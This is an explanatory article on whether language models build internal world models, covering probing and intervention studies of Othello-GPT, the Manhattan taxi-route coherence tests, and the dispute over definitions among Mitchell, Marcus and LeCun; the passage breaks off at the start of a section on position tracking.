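# Can language models build and use world models? What they hold internally and what external scaffolding adds

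## World models, scaffolds and the question in dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A world model is a representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes, which can be used to predict the consequences of actions. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs have world models or only reproduce patterns in text written by people who do. A 2022 survey of language-processing researchers included a related question, whether some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. The answers split almost evenly, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025).

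Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table using a hand-built model of them. Hand-built models coped badly with anything messier, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that the world is its own best model. Neural networks revived the idea but made the models harder to locate. SHRDLU's programmers knew where its model was because they had put it there. If a language model contains a model of a floor plan or a game board, it was produced by training, and researchers have to search the network to find it.

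### How a language model produces text

The network processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how it generates text one token at a time. The network turns each token in a sequence into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each list, so that the numbers for "it" come to reflect whatever "it" refers to. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The network then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

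The activations change with every input, but the weights, which are the strengths of the network's connections, stay as training set them. Training first has the network predict an enormous body of text, then uses further rounds to teach it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The context is the sequence the network receives at a given step, including the instructions, the conversation so far, any pasted documents and whatever the model has already written of its answer.

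Only the network's weights carry over from one call to the next. Providers may also store activations to save computing time, but running the same text again would reproduce them. When a chatbot appears to remember last week's conversation, the software around it has saved information and put it back into the context. So a model that has spent an hour working out the plan of a building has that plan on the next call only if the context contains it or the text needed to work it out again.

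This also explains why writing things down helps a model. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each token it writes joins the context, so the model can read the earlier steps as it continues. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve step-by-step problems that they cannot solve in a single pass through the network. They also note that the soundness of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right. A sound chain of thought is therefore weak evidence about what the network computed.

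### Three claims about one house

Take a small house with four rooms of equal size. The kitchen is east of the living room, the pantry is north of the kitchen, and the study is north of the living room. Doors join the living room to the kitchen, the kitchen to the pantry, and the living room to the study. A key lies in a kitchen drawer. Someone gives this description to a language model, and it answers a few questions correctly. To say that it "has a world model" of the house could now mean any of the following:

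- **Encoding:** the network's activations encode the layout.
- **Coherence:** that encoding hangs together well enough to answer new questions.
- **Use:** the system can write the layout down and work from what it has written.

The encoding claim concerns an internal world model, meaning one held in a network's weights and activations. Researchers can't observe such a model directly, so they infer it from measurements or behaviour. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Here they would run descriptions of many houses through the network, record the activations, train a probe to name the room east of the living room, and test it on houses it wasn't trained on. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers carry out an intervention, in which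 they change the activations and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If they alter the activations so that the probe predicts the pantry instead of the kitchen, the model's directions should change to match.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", put the encoding claim in exact form. Let $W$ be the house, $\alpha$ the act of describing it in words, $f_1$ the network up to some chosen layer, and $g$ the probe. Let $\varphi$ be the function that turns a house into its floor plan. The activations contain a world model if

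$$g(f_1(\alpha(W))) = \varphi(W).$$

In other words, describing the house, running the description through the network and reading off the activations gives the same plan as drawing it from the house itself, though real networks will satisfy this only approximately. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, because a powerful enough probe could work out the plan itself from a scrambled copy of the description, even if the network had not. For a similar reason, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the plan straight from the input. Their definition covers the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work, so it is weaker than the definition at the start of this section.

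Coherence is harder to achieve. The pantry lies directly east of the study, although the description doesn't mention this. If a builder cuts a door between those two rooms and the door from the living room to the kitchen jams, the route to the kitchen becomes north, east and south. A network could encode each neighbouring pair of rooms correctly, pass every probe described so far, and still fail to find this route, because it holds a collection of local facts and rules that nothing keeps consistent. Quanta Magazine calls such collections "bags of heuristics". A world model also has to stay coherent as the situation changes. If Anna carries the key from the kitchen to the study and then locks the study door, answering a question about the key requires state tracking, which is keeping a correct record of a situation as a series of actions changes it.

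Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a scale for how coherent a world model is, which Mitchell illustrates with the solar system. The lowest level is a look-up table of stored answers. Above that is a map, which can answer questions whose answers nobody stored, such as which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, adds change over time. A simulator that includes gravity can also show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun grew heavier. Mitchell points out that all of these are tools that need a user, and that the user does part of the work. For example, somebody, or some other part of the network, has to search a floor plan to find a way round a jammed door.

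The use claim is about an explicit world model, which is written down outside the network in a form that people or programs can read, check and edit. For the house, it might be a table or a knowledge graph, which is a set of things (nodes) joined by named relations (edges), each written as a triplet such as *kitchen, is east of, living room*. It might also be a program that takes a room and a direction and returns the room they lead to. When the door jams, deleting a single edge from the graph lets an ordinary search routine find the new route. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, proposed this kind of division of labour, in which a neural network translates sentences into a probabilistic program and the reasoning runs on the program.

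Writing things down matters most under partial observability, when an agent sees only part of its surroundings at a time and must remember the rest. For example, an agent that starts in the study without the description above, which covers the whole house, sees only that room and its doors.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. A network with a muddled encoding of the layout might still copy the triplets out of the description one by one, and the search routine would do the remaining computation. Another network might encode the layout cleanly but write it down only if asked.

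### Where the main positions differ

Mitchell defines world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", and they must capture causes and yield predictions. The compression requirement rules out a long list of special cases, even one that gives the right answers. By "simulatable" she means that one can run the model forward to see what would happen under different conditions. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell concluded that strong evidence for such models in LLMs was still missing. She granted some evidence from small networks trained on narrow domains. The best known of these networks learned from move lists of the board game Othello.

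Others think that learning to predict text produces world models. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls text a projection of the world and says that a network trained to predict it learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of what lies behind it. If a long story set in the house contains the words "She left the study, crossed the living room, turned east and stood in the", the best guess at the next word depends on the floor plan. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error across more stories than any list of memorised continuations could cover, so a representation of layouts would help. In the DeepLearning.AI letter *Does AI Understand the World*, the writer has "little doubt" that LLMs trained on human text build world models, and Quanta Magazine lists Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah among those who share this view.

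The last step is weak because a large enough stock of rules of thumb also lowers the prediction error, and nothing in the argument shows that training will find the floor plan first. The opposite mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, is to infer that a trained network does nothing but predict tokens because training rewards token prediction. The training objective does not settle what a network computes, so one has to examine the trained network to find out.

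In his mid-2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some set of entities. His examples are a database of people and their addresses, and the record of the board inside a chess program. He objects that in an LLM one cannot point to where information about a given person is stored, or to the procedure that updates it. The errors he cites in support come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are more dated than his definition. By January 2026, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he was more specific, requiring "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" of such matters as time, space and causality.

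Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agrees with Marcus that LLMs fall short but disagrees about the remedy. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he described a world model as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. That is close to the narrow definition in reinforcement learning, where researchers often mean a learned transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and an action (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). In his slides for the lecture (*World Models*, 2026), LeCun contrasts two ways to build an agent. The first, in which he includes LLM-based agents, maps the current state directly to an action. The second uses a world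 model to predict the results of various actions and searches for a sequence that accomplishes the task.

LeCun attributes the shortfall partly to data. He estimates that a typical LLM trains on about 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes alone. His proposed design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), learns from video and other sensor data and makes predictions in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he again said at Sciences Po in September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that in October he acknowledged that they excel where sequences are predictable, as in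 coding and mathematics.

LeCun has a stake in the outcome, since his company AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars to develop the alternative. More importantly, his argument is strongest for systems that process camera input or control robot arms. A house described to the model in four sentences is closer to the predictable material he concedes LLMs can handle. We would have to test whether an LLM-based agent can foresee the effects of its actions in such a house, because the diagram of two kinds of agent does not settle that question.

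This dispute is partly about what "world model" means. Suppose a simple probe recovers the floor plan from a network's activations without error, and intervening on those activations changes the network's directions as expected. Li and colleagues could call that a world model, provided the plan could not simply be read off the input. Mitchell would ask whether the encoding is compressed and whether it can be run forward. LeCun would want it to predict what an action does, and Marcus would still want a record that can be looked up and updated. They could all accept the measurement and still disagree because their definitions differ, so more probing would not settle the question.

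Mitchell and Sutskever, by contrast, define world models in nearly the same way, as compressed, abstract and fit for use, but disagree about whether LLMs have them. Their disagreement is about evidence, so experiments can help resolve it. To separate disputes about definitions from disputes about evidence, Mitchell suggests asking what questions one should be able to answer with the supposed model, how easily, and how well the model should carry over to new situations.

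### The model and the model with its scaffold

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, structured state or a fixed working procedure. People who make benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often call it a harness. For example, an agent might have to find a key in a house while seeing only one room at a time. On each turn, the scaffold gives the model a context containing the goal, a description of the current room and a saved floor plan. The model replies with a move and any corrections to the plan. The scaffold carries out the move, saves the corrected plan and calls the model again. By the fortieth turn, the system has a floor plan that it lacked at the start, even though the model's weights never change and no activations need to be kept between turns.

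The opposite arrangement is bare prompting, which tests a model with only a text prompt and its conversation history, without tools or external memory. The distinction is not completely sharp, because a model can write its map into a reply and refer back to it later. But nothing outside the model checks that map, keeps it in order or searches it.

The model alone and the model with its scaffold are separate objects of study because the same result means different things for each. If the agent walks in circles under bare prompting, the network may have no usable encoding of the house. Or it may have one but fail to keep it up to date over forty turns, which a saved plan would fix. Millière and Buckner distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Elicitation means trying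 to get a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, more computation or training. A failure after little elicitation is weak evidence about what the model could do after more, which matters a lot when the ability is dangerous.

A scaffold can supply the explicit, retrievable record that Marcus demands, though he regards external tools such as web search as only a partial workaround. What a success shows about the model then depends on who made the record. If a programmer typed in the floor plan, a successful search for the key shows that the model can follow a plan. If the model drew the plan itself as it moved from room to room, the same success is also evidence that it can build one.

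## Othello-GPT: finding a game board inside a network

Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello instead of ordinary text. It has become the standard test case for internal world models because the "world" behind the moves is a 64-square board, and a short program can compute the board after any sequence of moves. Researchers can therefore check what they find in the network against the actual board, while such a check is seldom possible with ordinary text.

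Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. Suppose white holds B4, C4 and D4, and black holds E4. If black plays A4, all three white discs turn black. The move list records only "A4", but whether later moves are legal may depend on the three squares that changed. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that legality depends on how discs are arranged across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

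### Training on move lists

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Each token started as a random list of numbers, so the network had no built-in information that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board. Its only task was to predict the next move. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy. Another learned from human championship games, of which the researchers had about 140,000.

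They then gave the networks partial games from outside the training data and checked whether the most probable next move was legal. The network trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the one trained on championship games 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether memorised games could explain this, the researchers removed every training game that began with C5, one of black's four possible opening moves, and trained a new network on the rest. On sequences absent from its training data, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

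The 0.01% figure covers only the network's top choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves. This total grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. A program containing the rules would give illegal moves zero probability.

### Reading the board with probes

Good predictions leave open how the network makes them, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. For one square, a linear probe has the form

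$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

Here $x$ is the list of 512 activations at a chosen layer after the latest move, and $W$ is a 3 × 512 table of learned weights. Multiplying $W$ by $x$ gives one score each for black, white and empty, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so the probe can do very little computing of its own.

The linear probes did badly. Even at the best layer they got 20.4% of squares wrong, against 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about which moves occurred. Li and colleagues then tried a slightly stronger probe,

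$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the probe can do more than add. Its error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer, or about one square per board. On the untrained network the same kind of probe still got more than 25% of squares wrong. If the probe had been working out the board for itself, it would have succeeded there too. For the championship network the best error was 9.4%, about six squares per board.

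Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been trained on the wrong categories. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so the relevant fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when they labelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, but never got above 75% when the labels were black, white and empty.

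Some algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The network encodes the product $ct$, which is +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move. Recovering the colour requires multiplying by $t$ again, since $c = (ct)t$. The linear probe failed because it cannot multiply two quantities that both vary from position to position, whereas the two-layer probe succeeded because it can approximate that multiplication.

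The relabelled probe is better evidence for a world model because the probe itself does less of the computation. It also shows how easily a negative result can mislead. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network barely represents the board, when in fact the network represented it in a form better suited to the task.

### Changing the board

Even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the board. When several descriptions of the state can be decoded from the same activations, a probe's accuracy also does not show which of them the network uses (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*).

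An intervention addresses this directly. Li and colleagues took a partial game with board $B$ and defined a target board $B'$ that differed in the colour of one disc. They then adjusted the activations until the probe reported $B'$, using repeated steps of the form

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The best-performing set-up edited activations at five successive layers, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the old board from unedited activations.

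If $B'$ has $N$ legal moves, the network's $N$ most probable moves should now be exactly those. The researchers counted as errors every illegal move on the network's list and every legal move missing from it. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. They repeated the test on 1,000 positions whose target boards cannot arise in legal play, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence because the training data cannot contain continuations for such boards, so the later layers must be computing legal moves from the edited representation.

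Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square. This left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02. The simpler edit is also more convincing, because a long optimisation can find strange activations that happen to produce the desired output, while adding one known vector is unlikely to.

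An intervention can show that the network uses its board representation, but it can't rule out other methods. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read a fully correct board. Late in the game, most squares are full and the empty ones are increasingly likely to be legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation in these positions still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both the board representation and shortcuts that don't depend on it.

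There is less evidence about how the network represents changes to the board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "this disc has just flipped", and removing it cut the errors from 1.686 to 0.486, a weaker effect than editing the board itself. Later, Cao and colleagues showed that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones, and also three kinds of illegal move from each other: playing on an occupied square, failing to enclose any discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. The distinction between kinds of illegal move is the more interesting result, because any network that predicts legal moves has to carry information about legality somewhere. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses this distinction.

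### One board or many local rules?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a network with an internal model of something outside it. The main objection is that the network may contain a large collection of local rules rather than a model of the game. A programmer would write one procedure for enclosing discs and apply it to every square in every direction, but the network might have thousands of separate rules for particular patterns in particular places.

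There is good evidence for such rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron, a single unit of the network, that earlier researchers had decoded. Roughly, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. That is correct in the example at the start of this section, but not always, because the player may have chosen A4 to enclose discs along a column or diagonal instead. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

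To find out how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each one. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most four deep, about the contents of squares and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. They also switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal, then compared the effect in positions with that pattern and in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 4×4 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the targeted pattern and in 0.76% of the others. So the neurons do what their rules describe, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms also support the prediction. Singh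 and colleagues cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit the pattern of local rules.

One reply is that a network of this shape could hardly work out the board any other way. The obvious method is to go through the game and flip the discs after each move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer, the type of network used here, would need as many layers as moves to do this, and Othello-GPT has only eight. It has to reconstruct the board from all the moves at once, and running many small checks in parallel is a reasonable way to do so.

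A stronger reply is that the local rules are compatible with a board representation. The rules in the early layers explain how the network computes the board, and those in layers 5 and 6 explain how it gets from the board to legal moves. Researchers can still edit the representation between them one square at a time, and the network's predictions for moves on other squares change correctly. If the network only linked patterns of past moves directly to predictions, there would be no reason to expect these edits to work, especially on boards that no legal game could produce.

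Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for more unity in the board representation itself. Ordinary linear probes give 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each kind of content, and scores every combination as

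$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c.$$

The matrix $B$ is computed from the activations and records which contents go with which squares. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the linear probes' parameters. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The learned square vectors lie on a curved surface that follows the rows and columns of the board.

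Most of the reduction from 192 directions to 104 would be possible whatever the network had learned. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the probabilities, so two directions per square, or 128 in total, are always enough. The new probe's further reduction to 104 is some evidence of structure shared between squares, and the geometry adds to it, but neither shows that the network has a general rule for enclosing discs. The network at best partly meets Melanie Mitchell's requirement that a world model be compressed.

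The most serious challenge concerns coherence. Vafa and colleagues tested which games a trained network treats as equivalent when it learns a new task. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a small number of labelled games. Different move orders can lead to the same board, so a network that generalises by board should give the same label to all games that end in the same position, and should often give different labels to games that end in different ones. The Othello networks instead tended to generalise by the set of legal next moves, treating different boards as equivalent if they allowed the same moves.

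This fits the training, which rewarded only legal moves. The intervention results still hold, because a network can represent the board in detail and still rely on a coarser summary when it learns a new task from a few examples. But the finding is a reason to expect less from the board representation outside the original task.

The championship network does worse. In an earlier study by Vafa and others, cited by Cao and colleagues, this network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another, although both led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. The same study found that a network trained on New York taxi routes can give good directions from an incoherent map. The Othello network trained on random games did treat identical boards alike. The difference probably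 lies in the data, since random play covers unusual positions that strong players avoid. Anyone who claims that "Othello-GPT has a world model" should therefore specify which of the two networks they mean.

### Seven models that resemble one another

Most of this evidence comes from one small network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the same two collections of games. The largest have about seven billion parameters, compared with 25 million for Othello-GPT. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of the results were wrong.

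Instead of training probes for individual squares, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internal representations with each other. They ran the same games through two models, collected the final-layer activations $F_1$ and $F_2$, and looked for a linear map that brings one as close as possible to the other:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert WF_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

The supervised version of the method uses matching pairs of positions from the two models, while the unsupervised version has no pairs and finds the map from the overall shape of the two sets of activations. Yuan and Søgaard then measured how similar the aligned activations were.

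They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which they describe as identifying the right positions on a board without training that links moves to a board. However, their detailed results give the similarity between pairs of models, which ranges from 69.2% to 97.2%. This doesn't show that either model matches the true board, since two models could look very similar because both encode the move number or the list of squares already played.

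The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. Among these, BART and Mistral reached the highest similarity, 97.2%, on the random games, yet their predictions were illegal 31.7% and 34.4% of the time, respectively. With error rates this high, their similarity cannot come from an accurate shared board. The study is good evidence that different designs can learn the task and organise it in similar ways, but the evidence that they represent the board still comes from the probes and interventions.

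### From a game network to a language model

Othello is an unusually favourable case. The move list fully determines the board, the rules never change, and the network is trained on millions of games from one small world. But most language models are trained on ordinary text, which describes countless situations, most of them incompletely.

Yuan and Søgaard showed that larger models can learn Othello, but not that training on text first helps them do so. Models trained on language first often did worse than the same designs trained only on Othello. On the championship games, language training raised BART's error from 4.7% to 13.7% but lowered Mistral's from 4.2% to 3.3%. The trained models did capture some spatial structure. In the example positions that Yuan and Søgaard examined, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board.

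The best-known early evidence from models trained on ordinary text is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023). They ran the names of places through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the activations. The probes worked for places around the world, in the United States and in New York City, and similar probes could estimate dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity tracked location or time. The result shows that a network can learn something like a map from text alone.

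This map may be weaker evidence of a world model than Othello-GPT's board. Nearby towns tend to appear in the same articles, so a network that learns which names occur together will learn a good deal of geography. The network may also make little use of the coordinates a probe can read, whereas interventions on Othello-GPT showed that its board representation affects the moves it predicts. Finally, city locations are fixed, so training can store them in the weights, while Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the moves in each new game.

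Success on a board game also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data they used. One can predict an orbit from its shape without knowing the force behind it, as Kepler did before Newton. Predicting legal moves in Othello without keeping track of the discs is much harder. Training seems most likely to produce a representation of the world when accurate prediction requires one.

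For the four-room house from the previous section, a language model has to build the layout from a few sentences, as Othello-GPT builds its board from moves, but without having trained on millions of examples from that same small world. A convincing test would probe for a relation that the description leaves out, such as the pantry lying east of the study, and then check whether editing the activations to move the pantry changed the model's directions for every route through it.

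## New York taxi routes: good directions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Manhattan's known street plan to test whether a network that gives good directions must have a coherent map. Their main tests examine only the network's outputs, whereas researchers had used probes to look for the Othello board inside a network. A network counts as coherent if all its predictions fit a single street plan, whichever route the taxi took to its current position.

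### Three kinds of route

The researchers placed the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides on a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Because the ride records don't include the turns, the researchers generated the routes themselves. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and then a list of compass directions such as N, NW and E. It never names the intersections along the way.

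They built three training sets: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths computed after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and 91 million random walks. For each set they trained a small transformer (89 million parameters) and a large one (1.5 billion) and kept the better predictor, which was the small one for shortest paths and the large one for the other two.

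All three networks did very well by the usual standards. For origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues treat the city as a finite automaton, a finite set of states with rules for which state each symbol leads to. The symbols are turns, and each state combines the taxi's current intersection with its destination, which makes about 21 million states. A turn where there is no street leads to a "reject" state.

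Two routes that end in the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, because the taxi's past has no effect on which streets exist. The compression test checks whether a network treats the continuations of two such routes alike. If the automaton has no redundant states, the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory guarantees that two routes ending in different states differ in at least one allowed continuation. The distinction test checks whether the network's output reflects these differences.

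A city with six intersections is enough to show how a model can predict legal turns but fail both tests. In this example, all streets are two-way, no street joins intersections 2 and 5, every ride starts at intersection 1, and destinations don't matter.

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
|           |
4 --- 5 --- 6
```

Suppose a toy model starts by going east or south with equal probability. After that, it always reverses its last move with 60% probability, goes east with 20% and goes south with 20%. A taxi can always go back the way it came, so the model's most probable move is always legal, and it scores 100% on the usual test of next-step prediction even though it contains no map. The other tests count any move with a probability of at least 1% as permitted.

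| Ride so far | Now at | Legal moves | Most probable move | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, E, S | 6 | N, W | N | N, E, S |
| S, E, E | 6 | N, W | W | W, E, S |
| E | 2 | E, W | W | W, E, S |
| S, E | 5 | E, W | W | W, E, S |

The top two rides end at the same intersection, but the model permits north after one and not after the other, so it fails the compression test. The bottom two end at different intersections that have the same legal next moves, but "east, then south" is legal from intersection 2 and runs off the map from intersection 5. The model permits the same continuations after both rides, so it fails the distinction test.

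To turn this into a score, let $L(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set that the model permits after route $s$. The boundary $B(q_1,q_2)$ contains the continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and first become illegal from $q_2$ at their last step. $B^m(s_1,s_2)$ is the same thing computed from what the model permits. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B(q_1,q_2) \cap (L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^m(s_1,s_2) \cap (L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|B^m(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

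Recall is the share of real differences that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The toy model has a recall of 0 for intersections 2 and 5. The compression test compares routes that lead to the same state, so $q_1 = q_2$ and any difference the model finds is false. A pair of routes therefore scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

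Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model's next-step predictions are exact, permitting all the legal moves and no others after every possible route, the model has recovered the whole automaton. But a model can come very close to that standard and have recovered nothing of the automaton. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

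### Scores and detours

The table gives the results by training set, with 1 as a perfect score. In the detour tests, the researchers overrode the network's proposed turns with a given probability, forcing another legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The forced turn was either random or, in the adversarial version, the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

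| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
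| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Valid routes, 75% adversarial detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

The two networks trained on efficient routes handle even occasional detours badly. When one turn in ten is forced, fewer than 10% of their routes remain valid, whereas a driver with a map could find another way.

The random-walk network is far more robust. It also had about 30 times as many training routes as the shortest-paths network and 17 times as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of route variety. However, the noisy-paths network did no better than the shortest-paths network, even though it had ten times as many routes and was as large as the random-walk network. Variety therefore seems the likelier cause, since random walks visit places and make turns that no efficient route would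 include.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of origin and destination and gave them to an algorithm that starts from the true intersections and adds a false street only when a route can't be matched to true ones. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and mislabelled turns at random, at the network's error rate. The map built from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the network's map.

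The same tests work on ordinary language models if the task is small enough. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4, puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often judged a further clue possible after one set but not after the other. Compression scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the scores are less informative now than the finding that a model can solve the puzzles yet often fail to treat equivalent clues alike.

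### Is the map wrong, or does the network lose its place?

A strange map drawn from a network's routes could mean that the network's internal map is wrong, or that the internal map is good but the network sometimes tracks its position incorrectly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue for the second explanation in *World Modeling in Transformers*, based on the activations of the random-walk network.

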